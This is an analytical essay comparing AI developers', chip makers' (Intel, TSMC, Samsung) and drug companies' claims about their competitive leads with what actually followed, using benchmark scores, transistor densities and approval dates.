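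Sam Altman's best-known claim is harder to judge than its reputation suggests. At an event in India in June 2023, someone asked him whether a small team with about $10 million could build a foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model behind ChatGPT. He said it was hopeless to compete with OpenAI on this, but told them to try anyway. OpenAI's lead then shrank quickly. *OpenAI's lead over other AI companies has largely vanished* (Kahn, 2024) reports on that year's *State of AI* report, which found that models from Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta had equalled GPT-4o or narrowly passed it on some benchmarks. OpenAI kept an edge in reasoning because of its o1 model.

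xAI was a newcomer, founded in 2023, but it had far more than $10 million. The same goes for DeepSeek, which began that year with a hedge fund behind it. If Altman meant that nobody new could catch OpenAI, he was wrong within about a year and a half. If he meant only the small team in the question, there is no clear counterexample. A list of famous mistakes would probably include the remark, and a careful list would have to leave it unscored.

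Altman has also implied that OpenAI was behind. In late 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, he sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red". Gemini 3 Pro did lead on the ECI, with a score of 153.4 against 150.5 for GPT-5 Pro, OpenAI's best released model. The best scores on the index have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a three-point gap equals about two and a half months of progress at that rate. But OpenAI closed the gap in 23 days with GPT-5.2, presumably because the model was nearly finished when Google released Gemini 3.

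### Claims about China

AI developers usually compare one company's model with another's when they make claims about American rivals. They tend to treat China as a single rival and say how far behind it is, instead of naming a model that will catch up.

Stellar Moments' *Dario Amodei on the Exponential That's About to Zoom Past Us* (2026) summarises an interview from January 20, 2026, in which Anthropic's chief executive argued that Chinese models had never really caught up and that DeepSeek had tuned its models for benchmarks. ECI scores support him. The strongest Chinese model at that time, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 146.6, about eight points behind GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level seven and a half months before DeepSeek reached it. Open-weight models also have a longer lag on benchmarks with private questions, which fits his claim about tuning but doesn't prove it for DeepSeek.

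By July his description would have needed more qualification. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 third in the world with 57 points, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. It trailed only Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on June 9, and the week-old GPT-5.6 Sol. On that index Moonshot was about five weeks behind. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) says the model's debut rattled Silicon Valley. But the government tests found the same model well behind the leading American models at writing exploits, so how close China was to catching up depended heavily on the ability being tested.

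The most precise claim about China in the table came from someone outside the industry, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On April 14, 2026, he said American AI was three to six months ahead, according to Curtis in *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. A week earlier, the Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.1, which scored 150.7 on the ECI. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score 4.6 months before GLM-5.1's release, and GPT-5 Pro had come within 0.2 points of it six months before. Both gaps fall within Bessent's range, as does the four-month average lag that Epoch AI found for open-weight models that spring.

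A single figure for China can go out of date quickly, even for one ability. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. AISI's internal tests of earlier open-weight models found a cyber lag of six to ten months. In mid-2026 it found a lag of four to seven months for the best ones, and by October Epoch AI's estimate was six to seven. An executive who put the lead at eight months could have been right or wrong depending on the date.

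Developers have also claimed that China is about to overtake the United States. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Altman warned US intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that it was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Neither statement gives a lag in months, so neither is in the table. They show that American executives may stress a Chinese threat in one setting and an American lead in another. When they compare themselves with domestic rivals, however, they usually claim that their own company is ahead or on its way to the lead.

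Chinese developers, too, sometimes report that they trail a competitor. Moonshot published a test in which Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash at exploiting software flaws. But the lower score also supported Moonshot's public claim that it had reduced the model's hacking skills.

### Whether the errors run one way

The claims in the table that were clearly wrong were too optimistic about the speaker's own company. Zuckerberg expected Meta to reach first place, which it never did, and Musk expected Grok 4.7 to beat models that it only equalled. Graham's estimate erred in the same direction for the first rival. Musk's March 2026 forecast was the only one that proved too cautious, and only if matching OpenAI is enough to fulfil it.

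This pattern is probably exaggerated because failed boasts attract more attention than private underestimates. Reporters can write about a failed boast and competitors can quote it, but a company that privately expected to lose its lead and then kept it has made no public mistake. The table can't distinguish real overconfidence from this selection effect, and two clear misses would be thin evidence anyway.

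It may be more useful to distinguish claims about existing models from forecasts about future ones. Musk was roughly right that Grok 4.5 was close to Opus, and he readily admitted that Grok 4.7 and 4.8 were behind Anthropic's newest models. Amodei and Bessent were right about how things stood when they spoke. The claims that missed were mostly predictions about models that the speakers' companies hadn't finished. Two exceptions are the boast about Grok 4 Heavy, which concerned an existing model, and the March forecast, which partly came true.

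AI developers sometimes underestimate their own progress, at least in sales. Anthropic reached its revenue target for the end of 2026, $30 billion a year, eight months early, while OpenAI missed internal targets for revenue and users, as Axios reported that spring. Anthropic's forecast was much too pessimistic, even though the company had good reason to get it right. But revenue depends on customers as well as capability, so these errors are weak evidence of the size of either company's technical lead.

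## What chip makers claimed about their lead and what followed

Chip makers have claimed leads over one another for much longer than AI developers have, and they often state those leads in years. Their claims are easier to check, because anyone can buy a chip, cut it open and measure it. In the clearest case, Intel said in March 2017 that it was three years ahead of the industry in manufacturing. By April 2018 the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes chips that other companies design, was mass-producing chips of a comparable generation, and Intel had just postponed volume production of its own to 2019.

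### Node names and transistor density

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology. Nodes have names such as 14nm or 10nm (nanometres), and a smaller number is supposed to mean smaller transistors. Until the mid-1990s, according to Moore in *The Node Is Nonsense*, the number matched two dimensions of the features on a chip. Each generation made both about 30% smaller, which halved the area of a transistor and doubled the number that would fit. The two dimensions then stopped matching each other, but the numbers in the names kept falling as before. Intel's 22nm chips of 2011 had gates (the parts that switch the current) 26nm long, fins 8nm wide, and no dimension of 22nm. Each company also picks its own names, so one company's 10nm chips can be as dense as another's 7nm chips.

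A better comparison is the number of transistors per square millimetre. Dividing a whole chip's transistors by its area doesn't work well, because designers include different amounts of memory and aim for different speeds. *Intel on Moore's Law* (Pell) reprints a 2017 editorial in which Mark Bohr, Intel's director of process architecture, proposed using two standard building blocks instead. These are a small logic gate with four transistors, called a NAND gate, and a larger circuit called a scan flip-flop.

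density = 0.6 × (NAND transistors ÷ NAND area) + 0.4 × (flip-flop transistors ÷ flip-flop area)

The weights reflect the mix of small and large circuits in a typical design. An outsider can partly reproduce the result from published dimensions. *10 nm technology leadership* (Mistry, 2017) gives Intel's 10nm process a cell height of 272nm and a spacing of 54nm between gates. A NAND gate is about three spacings wide, or 162nm, so its four transistors occupy about 0.044 square micrometres, a density of about 91 million per square millimetre. Intel's weighted total was 100.8 million, so the flip-flop's density must be about 116 million.

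*Foundries Need Clear Benchmarks* (Merritt, 2017) called Intel's formula "somewhat self-serving" and noted that rivals did not respond to it, probably because Intel really was ahead on density. The formula also leaves out memory cells, speed, power use and cost. Moore quotes Intel's chief technology officer, Michael Mayberry, as saying that no single number can capture how good a node is.

### The three-year lead of March 2017

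Intel first forecast a three-year lead on a slide at its investor day in February 2017, referring to the time when its competitors would launch their 10nm processes (Cutress, 2017, *Intel Confirms 8th Gen Core on 14nm*). On March 28, Stacy Smith, who ran manufacturing, wrote, "Today we have about a three-year lead in process technology." In a presentation that day, Mistry called Intel's 10nm "a full generation ahead" of other companies' 10nm and said manufacturing was on track to start in the second half of the year.

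Intel's claim of a three-year lead had some basis. Electronics Maker explained that Samsung's new 10nm process was about as dense as Intel's 14nm process, which was nearly three years old. That is a reasonable way to measure a past gap, but it didn't show that Intel was ahead in March 2017. *Intel Unveils 10, 22nm Processes* (Merritt, 2017) reported Intel's estimate that TSMC and Samsung were already making 10nm chips at about half the density of Intel's planned 10nm process. Intel's plan was for 100.8 million transistors per square millimeter, so its rivals were at about 50 million, while Intel's 14nm process, the best it had in volume production, managed 37.5 million. By Intel's own figures, its rivals were making denser chips than it was when it claimed the lead, and that lead depended on a 10nm process it hadn't finished.

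Intel had also chosen an easy comparison. In TechPowerUp's *Intel Corporation details 10 nanometer technology*, an analyst objected at the time that Intel's 10nm would really compete with other companies' 7nm. TSMC planned to mass-produce its 7nm in the first half of 2018, with a density roughly 1.63 times higher. If that figure was relative to TSMC's 10nm, it implied about 82 million transistors per square millimetre, a fifth less than Intel's 10nm. So the public schedules already suggested that TSMC would come close to Intel within about a year.

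Unlike Intel, TSMC kept to its schedule. EE Journal's *Who's on First?* quotes both companies' earnings calls from April 2018. TSMC's C.C. Wei said its 7nm process was in volume production and had already made more than 18 customer products. A week later, Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said the company was shipping 10nm chips "in low volume" and moving volume production from the second half of 2018 into 2019.

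| | Expected in March 2017 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Intel 10nm, volume production | Second half of 2017 | Postponed to 2018, then to 2019 |
| TSMC 7nm, volume production | First half of 2018 | Under way by April 2018 |
| Intel 10nm, millions of transistors per mm² | 100.8 | 100.8 to 106, on paper |
| TSMC 7nm, millions of transistors per mm² | About 82 | About 80 to 100 |

The density figures for TSMC are rough. The lower one comes from TSMC's forecast, and the upper one is Moore's figure for 7nm phone processors in general. The figure of 106 million for Intel comes from Pirzada's *About Intel's 10nm Process Lead*, a 2018 defence of the company. Pirzada argued that Intel still led because its 10nm was denser than every rival's 7nm, and that it was too early to declare the lead over until TSMC had launched its 7nm on time and Intel had confirmed a delay to its own 7nm, both of which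 later happened.

### Intel's delay and TSMC's progress

The slip formula for a realised lead applies to Intel if its three-year lead carries forward to its 10nm process, as investors would naturally have assumed. This calculation uses October 2017 as the middle of Intel's planned window, so rivals should have caught up three years later, by October 2020. It uses October 2019 as the actual date of volume production because Intel's target in 2018 was the second half of 2019. Any later date would make Intel's slip larger.

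| Basis of the claimed lead | Claimed lead (months) | TSMC's slip | Intel's slip | Realised lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's claim of three years | 36 | −30 | 24 | −18 |
| The two companies' published schedules | 6 | 0 | 24 | −18 |

Intel claimed a lead of 36 months but ended up 18 months behind, an error of 54 months. Its own delay accounts for 24 of those months. The other 30 are there because TSMC arrived much earlier than Intel's claim implied, though not early by TSMC's own schedule. If Intel had used that schedule, it would have claimed a lead of about six months, and its own delay would explain the whole error.

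Intel therefore made two separate mistakes, and delivering 10nm on time would have fixed only one of them. Even then, it would have been about half a year ahead of a slightly less dense process. Measuring the lead in generations may have contributed to the error. Intel expected three years between nodes, so a one-generation lead sounded like three years, but TSMC went from 10nm to 7nm volume production in little more than a year.

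The result depends on treating the two processes as equals. If the standard is instead Intel's full 100 million transistors, and the lower estimate for TSMC is correct, TSMC would not have matched Intel until its improved 7nm process. Wei expected that version to be 20% denser and to enter volume production in 2019, about when Intel's 10nm was due. Intel would then have been roughly level with TSMC instead of 18 months behind, but still far from three years ahead.

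Intel's density claim held up. On paper, its 10nm process was about twice as dense as other companies' 10nm. But Intel missed its schedule because of problems with yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. Krzanich said in 2018 that yields were improving more slowly than Intel had expected. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Now Content To 'Match' TSMC's Process Technology* reports that Intel later admitted its goal of 2.7 times the density of 14nm had been too aggressive. Intel had already struggled with a planned 2.4-fold increase for 14nm, and for 7nm it settled for doubling.

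By this explanation, the same decision gave Intel both its claimed lead and its delay. Mistry's slides presented self-aligned quad patterning as a world first. Pirzada's sources blamed the delay mainly on this technique, which prints lines in several passes to make them finer than the light would normally allow. A larger planned jump makes the claimed lead longer but also makes a delay more likely, so a bigger lead claim for an unfinished product deserves more skepticism. Intel's managers may also have fallen for the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own project to finish sooner than similar ones have.

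### Swan's forecast and the 7nm delay

By 2019 Intel had lowered its aims. Bob Swan, who had replaced Krzanich as chief executive, told a Credit Suisse conference that Intel's 7nm would match TSMC's 5nm and Intel's 5nm would match TSMC's 3nm. He did not mention, as Tom's Hardware pointed out, that Intel expected its 7nm in 2021, about a year after TSMC's 5nm.

Intel's lag grew. In July 2020, Intel (2020) announced that its 7nm processors would come about six months later than planned, because yields were about twelve months behind its internal target. SiliconANGLE (2020) reported that the first of them, for personal computers, was due in late 2022 or early 2023. Intel had evidently hoped to make up half of the lost year, but the six-month delay grew to about a year and a half. *TSMC Throws Shade At Intel's 18A Node* (Killian, 2023) gave December 2023 as the launch date for the first chips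 made with the process, which Intel had renamed Intel 4.

TSMC had 5nm processors in production in 2020, as planned. If Swan was right that the two processes were equivalent, Intel was now a little over three years behind. But he was too generous to Intel on memory cells. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's N2 process has a major advantage over Intel's 18A* gives a cell area of 0.024 square micrometres for Intel 4 and about 0.021 for TSMC's 5nm.

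In 2018, Pirzada was confident that the problems with 10nm wouldn't carry over to 7nm, because Intel would be using new equipment. The 7nm defect may well have had an unrelated cause. But Intel had missed its dates for the previous two generations, 14nm and 10nm, which was reason enough to doubt that it would meet them for 7nm.

### The lead Intel really had

Intel's claim in 2017 was believable partly because an earlier lead had been real. In 2011 it moved to FinFETs, transistors built as thin upright fins, which switch faster and waste less power than flat ones. Tom's Hardware judges that this put Intel more than a generation ahead of TSMC and other contract manufacturers. Those companies were just moving to 28nm and 32nm processes and still used flat transistors. For years after that, nobody seriously challenged Intel's process.

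This lead consisted of smaller features and a new transistor design, and Intel was already selling chips with both, whereas its 2017 lead was a forecast. Intel's managers still treat 22nm as a high point. In 2026 the finance chief, David Zinsner, said of falling defect rates on the company's next node that "we have not seen this performance since 22nm", according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*.

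Even so, the lead didn't help Intel everywhere. Its 22nm Atom chip for phones and tablets cost more to make than the best Arm-based chips and could barely match them, even though they used flat 28nm transistors, which were a generation behind Intel's. A company can therefore have a large lead in one technology without leading in the products that many customers want.

### The promise to lead again by 2025

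In July 2021, Intel's new chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, promised that the company would reach "process performance parity in 2024 and leadership by 2025" (quoted in Futurum Group's *Intel Provides its Multi-Year Roadmap Beyond 3nm to 20A*). *Intel's Process Roadmap to 2025* (Cutress, 2021) describes a plan for five process generations, ending with 18A. The name refers to 18 ångströms, or 1.8nm, but is no more meaningful than the earlier process names.

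Intel's promise had a deadline and an obvious rival, TSMC's 2nm process, N2. It was also specifically about "performance", which doesn't include density or cost. That wording was fortunate for Intel, because its 18A process is clearly less dense than N2. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* gives density estimates from TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart and analyses them, and TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density* (2025) gives a second set.

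| Process | TechInsights (millions per mm²) | TrendForce (millions per mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2 | 313 | 236 |
| Intel 18A | 238 | 184 |
| Samsung SF2 | 231 | – |
| N2's advantage over 18A | 32% | 28% |

The two sets of figures differ by about a quarter on the density of each process, but the ratio between the processes is nearly the same in both. Comparing densities across the sets would be meaningless, because 18A in one looks slightly denser than N2 in the other.

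Intel has a better case on speed. TechInsights thought 18A might be faster than N2, and in September 2026 Shilov (2026) referred to 18A's frequency lead in *Intel expects 14A to be 'within 5%' the performance of TSMC's A14*. But the same article reports that Intel expects its next process, 14A, to perform within 5% of TSMC's equivalent, which suggests that Intel may not consider its lead secure.

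The dates were more accurate than in 2017, though not perfect. Killian reported in 2023 that Intel planned 18A for early 2025 and TSMC planned N2 for the second half of that year. In October 2025 Intel said its first 18A processor, Panther Lake, was on track to reach the market that year (HotHardware's *Intel Rides AI Wave To Strong Q3 Earnings*). A month later, *Intel confirms steady 18A yield improvements and 14A progress* (Campbell, 2025) gave early 2026 as the planned release. Intel had lost the few months' head start it expected, but had nearly closed a three-year gap. In its second-quarter results, Intel (2026) also reported its first 18A server processor and said that an improved version of the process, 18A-P, had entered early production on schedule.

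The promise looks weakest on yields. Zinsner told analysts in October 2025 that yields were good enough to supply Panther Lake but too low for normal profits, and that they would reach industry standards only in 2027 (Tom's Hardware's *Intel's pivotal 18A process is making steady progress but still lags behind*). In May 2026 Intel's latest chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said yields were improving by 7% to 8% a month, according to TrendForce's *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected* (2026). Without a starting level, it is hard to tell from that rate how high yields were.

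Outside estimates of Intel's yields don't settle the question. In July 2026, TechNews' *AMD 也下單？* (2026) repeated an investment bank's figure of 85%. Four months later, Shilov's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (2026) reported 70% as a new milestone. Intel was reporting steady improvement, so yields presumably hadn't fallen by 15 points. Either the bank was too optimistic or the two figures refer to different chips.

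Customers are another test, because a company choosing a manufacturer for its own chips has good reason to compare processes carefully. In July 2026 Intel was making about 30,000 wafers a month on 18A, mainly for its own products (TechSpot's *Intel's troubled 18A chip process finally running smoothly*). *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026) puts the manufacturing division's third-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion. Intel's accounts cancelled out $6.3 billion of sales between its own divisions, so outside customers probably paid for only a small part. Microsoft's agreement in November covered a supply of Xeon processors and Intel's packaging technology, which joins finished pieces of silicon together, but did not include an order for Microsoft's own chips on 18A.

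Intel therefore kept Gelsinger's promise only if leadership means transistor speed, where it may be ahead. It trails in density, its finance chief has put its yield below the industry standard, and few outside customers have publicly chosen its 18A process. A fair assessment is that Intel reached parity about a year late and has not yet proven that it leads.

### TSMC's reply and Samsung's first

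An analyst asked Wei in October 2023 whether Intel's plans threatened TSMC's business. Killian quotes Wei as saying that TSMC judged N3P, its improved 3nm process, to be comparable to Intel's 18A in power, performance and area, and expected it to arrive earlier and cost much less. Wei added that TSMC's N2 would be better than both.

Wei's claim has held up much better than Intel's similar claims, although he had an interest in reassuring investors and both N2 and 18A were unfinished when he made it. N2 is about 30% denser than 18A by either set of estimates, and TechInsights' *2nm Semiconductor Process Comparison* describes N2 as in high-volume production in 2026. The claim is more doubtful on speed, because 18A may be faster than N2 and therefore probably faster than N3P as well.

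The memory density evidence for N3P is mixed. Tom's Hardware found 18A's memory cells closer in density to TSMC's 3nm than to N2, while PhoneArena's *Intel and TSMC's latest advanced nodes compete* reported equal memory density for 18A and N2. If PhoneArena was right, Wei was a little unfair to Intel. But his claim was broader than Intel's in 2017 because it covered timing, maturity and cost, which Intel's density comparison had left out. TSMC's record of meeting its dates also gave listeners a reason to believe him.

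In June 2022, Samsung announced that it was the first company to produce 3nm chips with gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current. Intel adopted the design with its 18A process and TSMC with its N2 process, which Killian reported was due in the second half of 2025. Samsung therefore started using the design about three years before TSMC.

Being first hasn't given Samsung the lead in manufacturing. TechInsights estimates that SF2, Samsung's later 2nm process, has yields of 50% to 60% four years after the announcement and is about a quarter less dense than N2. The SF2 chip it compared is the Exynos 2600, a phone processor Samsung designed itself, so it isn't evidence of demand from other companies. Starting early gave Samsung experience with a difficult design, but TSMC waited and then produced a denser version in high volume.

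### What outsiders could check

Chip makers' claims are unusually easy to check afterwards. A laboratory can measure a transistor with a microscope, and the result doesn't depend on how a question is worded, as an AI model's score can. Bohr pointed out that firms that take chips apart could readily verify his density figures. Nobody can take apart a closed AI model in this way to find out how it compares with a rival's unreleased one.

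Production dates are public as well. Companies announce volume production to investors on earnings calls, and EE Journal remarked that such a statement had better be true. A chip maker also has little reason to hide a finished process, because it needs to earn money from its expensive equipment. Smith put the cost of equipping one existing factory building at up to $7 billion. An AI developer, by contrast, can profit from a finished model without releasing it.

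The big manufacturers also share suppliers. Blackwood mentions Intel's work with ASML, which makes the machines that print the finest patterns, and with the equipment makers Lam Research and Applied Materials. Tom's Hardware noted in 2019 that Intel was following Samsung and TSMC in adopting ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography. Orders for such machines take years to fill, so it is hard for a company to get a generation ahead without its suppliers and their shareholders noticing.

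Yield is the exception, because only the manufacturer knows it well. Poor yields ruined Intel's schedules for both 10nm and 7nm, and in March 2017 an outsider couldn't have predicted how late the 10nm process would be. But TSMC's schedule and planned density were public. An outsider could have used them to estimate Intel's lead at about six months, rather than the three years Intel claimed, before anything had gone wrong in Intel's factories.

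## What drug companies predicted and what followed

Intel's record covers only one company and a few process generations. Drug development offers a larger sample, because regulators publish the date they authorise each medicine, and a British public body kept a file of the dates companies had predicted. Those predictions were mostly wrong, and usually too early, even though companies made them confidentially. Approval dates also show how long leads last. In the 2000s, the second drug of a given kind typically arrived two to five years after the first.

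### From trial to authorisation

A company with a promising compound tests it on people in three phases. Phase I trials check its safety in a small group. Phase II trials look for signs that it works and for the right dose, and phase III trials test it on hundreds or thousands of patients, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. The company then applies to a regulator, such as the European Medicines Agency (EMA) or the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for marketing authorisation, which is permission to sell the drug. *Timelines of translational science* reports that 102 drugs approved by the FDA between 2010 and 2014 spent an average of 9.4 years in clinical trials.

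*The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development* (DiMasi and Paquette, 2004) defines a drug class as a group of drugs that treat mainly the same conditions and have a similar chemical structure or work in the same way. The first drug approved in a class is called "first in class". Later ones are called follow-on drugs, or "me-too" drugs by their critics. The first drug's lead is the time between its approval and the second drug's. DiMasi and Paquette found that a substantial number of follow-on drugs had entered human trials before the first-in-class drug did.

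### Predictions made in confidence

The UK's National Institute for Health Research ran a horizon-scanning centre to give the health service advance notice of important new medicines. The centre asked companies when they expected to apply for European authorisation and when they expected to get it. *Accuracy of pharmaceutical company licensing predictions* (Doos, Ward and colleagues, 2016) compared these predictions with the actual dates for drugs authorised between 2009 and 2013. The centre had predictions for 123 of the 194 new drugs and new uses of existing drugs authorised in those years.

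The study counted a prediction as accurate if it was right to within a month. By that standard, companies got 44% of application dates right but only 24% of authorisation dates (26 of 108). In the other cases, authorisation came later than the company had predicted 59 times and sooner 23 times.

The late drugs also missed their predicted dates by more. New drugs that came late were 10.4 months late on average, while those that came early were 4.8 months early. If these averages hold for the whole sample, drugs came four to five months late on average. At the extremes, one company's predicted date was 75 months too early and another's was 15 months too late.

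The centre kept these predictions in a confidential system, so an optimistic date couldn't impress investors or patients, and it might have left the health service preparing at the wrong time. Much of the optimism was therefore probably honest error, though perhaps not all of it, since managers sometimes pass on dates they have promised to their own superiors. The study didn't compare the confidential dates with what the same companies were telling the public, so it can't show how much salesmanship adds to the optimism.

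Companies predicted when they would apply for authorisation more accurately than when they would receive it. The centre had both dates for 80 drugs, and companies predicted the application date accurately for 37 of them. Only 9 of those 37 won authorisation when the company expected, while 20 won it later and 8 sooner. Doos and colleagues point out that a company can partly decide when it applies, whereas the regulator decides when to authorise. The law limits how long the EMA may take, but the agency's requests for more information can add months. An AI company's estimate of its lead also depends on a rival it doesn't control, and it knows much less about that rival's schedule than a drug company knows about the regulator's.

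Accuracy improved surprisingly little as authorisation approached:

| Time from prediction to authorisation | Predictions | Accurate | Drug came later than predicted | Drug came sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 7 | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| 7–12 months | 12 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 13–18 months | 28 | 25% | 46% | 29% |
| 19–24 months | 16 | 25% | 44% | 31% |
| More than 24 months | 45 | 20% | 67% | 13% |

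Companies were right in 17 of 63 predictions (27%) from the last two years and 9 of 45 (20%) from earlier. The paper's abstract wrongly states that almost two-thirds of the short-term predictions were accurate. That figure is actually the share of accurate predictions that were short-term (17 of 26). The errors did become less one-sided. Late drugs outnumbered early ones by five to one in predictions made more than two years out, but by less than two to one in the last two years.

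Even that change is partly an effect of how the study measured time. It counted back from the actual authorisation date, not the predicted one. If a company predicts authorisation in 20 months and gets it in 40, the delay itself moves the prediction into the "more than 24 months" group, so long delays collect in the bottom row. Conversely, a drug authorised six months after the prediction can't have been more than six months late. The study also found that delays grew with the length of the forecast, but most of that relationship disappeared when it left out three predictions made more than five years ahead.

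The sample also leaves out every drug that failed. If a company expected authorisation in 2011 for a drug that was never authorised, its prediction was worse than any in the study. Drug companies' real record is therefore worse than 24%, though nobody can tell from this data by how much.

### Analysts' sales forecasts

A better-known study of forecasting in the industry examined financial analysts' sales forecasts rather than drug companies' forecasts of their leads. Cha and colleagues at the consultancy McKinsey published it in 2013, using about 1,700 forecasts for 260 drugs launched between 2002 and 2011. According to Fierce Pharma, the forecasts differed from the drugs' actual peak sales by 71% a year before launch, 58% at launch and 45% six years after launch. Forecasts for follow-on drugs were no better than those for first-in-class drugs, although analysts could already see how an earlier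 drug of the same kind had sold.

These errors were large but didn't lean strongly one way. *[LINK] Spread the wings of uncertainty, the research drug version*, a forum post, quotes the study's finding that more than 60% of forecasts missed by over 40%, yet the median forecast was within 4%. A commenter there objected that the forecasts came from Wall Street sell-side analysts, whose accuracy nobody had praised, and asked for companies' internal projections instead.

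Fierce Pharma's *Failure to launch?* describes a later report from L.E.K. Consulting, which found that 40% of drugs fell more than 20% short of the forecasts analysts made just before launch. L.E.K. noted that management expectations heavily inform those forecasts, so they may reflect some of the companies' own optimism. But the 40% figure doesn't prove that the forecasts were biased, because the article doesn't give the share of drugs that beat their forecasts by more than 20%.

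### How long first-in-class drugs stayed alone

DiMasi and Paquette measured leads directly in 72 drug classes whose first drug won US approval between 1960 and 1998, by looking up when the second drug followed. The median gap was 10.2 years for classes that began in the 1970s and 1.2 years for those that began between 1995 and 1998. The ulcer drug Tagamet, approved in 1977, led Zantac by almost six years. The painkiller Celebrex, approved on the last day of 1998, led Vioxx by less than five months. There were exceptions, such as Viagra, which was also approved in 1998 but led Levitra by more than five years.

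Leads became this short because follow-on drugs were already well advanced when the first drug in a class won approval. The share that had begun phase III trials by then rose from 3% for classes from the 1960s to 67% for classes from 1995 to 1998. *Competition Quickly Follows First-In-Class Approvals* (Mezher, 2015) reports similar figures from a later study by DiMasi's group at Tufts University. When the first drug in a class won approval between 2005 and 2011, 90% of follow-on drugs had reached phase I, 83% phase II and 57% phase III. *Competitive Development in Pharmacologic Classes* (DiMasi and Chakravarthy, 2016) also found that most follow-on drugs had a patent filing before the first approval.

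DiMasi and Faden (2011), in *Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D*, concluded that companies developing follow-on drugs are racing each other rather than imitating successful products. That conclusion suits the industry, which critics accuse of wasting money on copies, and the industry's trade association partly paid for the study. But approval dates are public, and a company that started its trials before a rival's drug succeeded can't have been copying that success.

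The trend in lead length is less certain. Applied Clinical Trials reports that the median gap fell from 4.7 years for classes that began between 1998 and 2004 to 2.3 years for those that began between 2005 and 2011. Both figures are longer than the 1.2 years that DiMasi and Paquette found for the late 1990s. All these studies cover only classes that already had a second drug, so they leave out any first drug that still had no rival when data collection ended. This shortens the medians, especially for recent classes, whose rivals had the least time to arrive. DiMasi and Paquette thought the problem was minor because few rivals to the missing drugs were still in trials. The 4.7-year figure suggests that it may have mattered more than they expected, though the two samples also contain different drugs.

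From these figures, we can estimate how well an outsider could have predicted a lead from the two companies' own dates. For new drugs, the errors in Doos and colleagues' study have a standard deviation of at least 6.5 months, if the overall shares of late and early drugs apply to them. Subtracting one company's date from the other's cancels out their shared optimism, but if their slips are otherwise unrelated, the typical error in the gap is at least nine months. That error is tolerable when the lead is 28 months, the median for 2005 to 2011. But a quarter of the second drugs in the Tufts study came within six months of the first, and in those classes the companies' dates couldn't reliably have predicted even which drug would come first.

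### Covid-19 vaccines

During the race for a Covid-19 vaccine, many companies publicly predicted when their vaccines would be ready, and some of the predictions were very accurate. On March 30, 2020, before testing its vaccine on anyone, Johnson & Johnson announced that the vaccine could be ready for emergency authorisation in early 2021. The FDA authorised it on February 27, 2021.

| Company | What it said | What followed | Slip |
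|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson & Johnson | March 2020: ready for emergency authorisation in early 2021 | US authorisation in February 2021 | None |
| Sanofi and GSK | April 2020: available by the second half of 2021 | EU authorisation in November 2022 | At least 10 months |
| AstraZeneca | May 2020: first deliveries in September 2020 | UK authorisation on December 30, 2020 | 3 months |
| Pfizer and BioNTech | July 2020: application as early as October 2020 | US application on November 20, 2020 | About 1 month |
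| Moderna | September 2020: no US application before November 25 | US application on November 30, 2020 | None |
| CureVac | April 2021: EU approval hoped for in May or June | Final efficacy of 48%; withdrew in October 2021 | Never arrived |

Moderna's forecast was easy to make because it looked only two months ahead and the trial was well under way. Most of Sanofi and GSK's delay came after an early version of their vaccine produced too weak a response in older people. CureVac expected approval within a month or two when its trial results ruled it out. A list of the vaccines that reached the market would omit CureVac, just as Doos and colleagues' sample omits failed drugs.

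Merck's chief executive, Kenneth Frazier, made the opposite mistake and underestimated his rivals. In July 2020 he said that people who promised a vaccine by the end of the year were doing the public a grave disservice. He had good reason for caution, since vaccines normally take years, but Pfizer and Moderna both had US authorisation by December 18. Merck, one of the most experienced vaccine makers, gave up its two candidates in January 2021 because they produced weak immune responses. An AI executive who underestimates rivals in this way overestimates the company's lead.

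Pfizer's one-month delay hardly changed its lead. In October 2020 the FDA asked vaccine makers for about two months of safety data after the last dose, and both Pfizer and Moderna had to wait for it. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on December 11 and Moderna's a week later. Pfizer's lead over Moderna was small, but both companies were months ahead of most competitors.

The vaccine race is unusual because governments bought doses in advance and companies built factories before they had trial results. It is also much better evidence about dates than about vaccine quality. Each trial compared a vaccine with a placebo, so none could show exactly how much better one vaccine was than another. Pfizer reported 95% efficacy and Moderna 94%, while Johnson & Johnson reported 66% against moderate to severe disease. But Johnson & Johnson's trial used a different definition of illness and ran later,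 partly in countries where new variants were spreading.

### Obesity drugs

Novo Nordisk and Eli Lilly have compared their products directly. Novo's Wegovy (active ingredient semaglutide) won US approval for obesity in June 2021, and Lilly's Zepbound (tirzepatide) followed in November 2023. Novo had the market for this new kind of drug largely to itself for those 29 months, close to the median lead in the Tufts study. The two drugs aren't strictly in the same class, because tirzepatide acts on a second hormone receptor as well as the one semaglutide targets.

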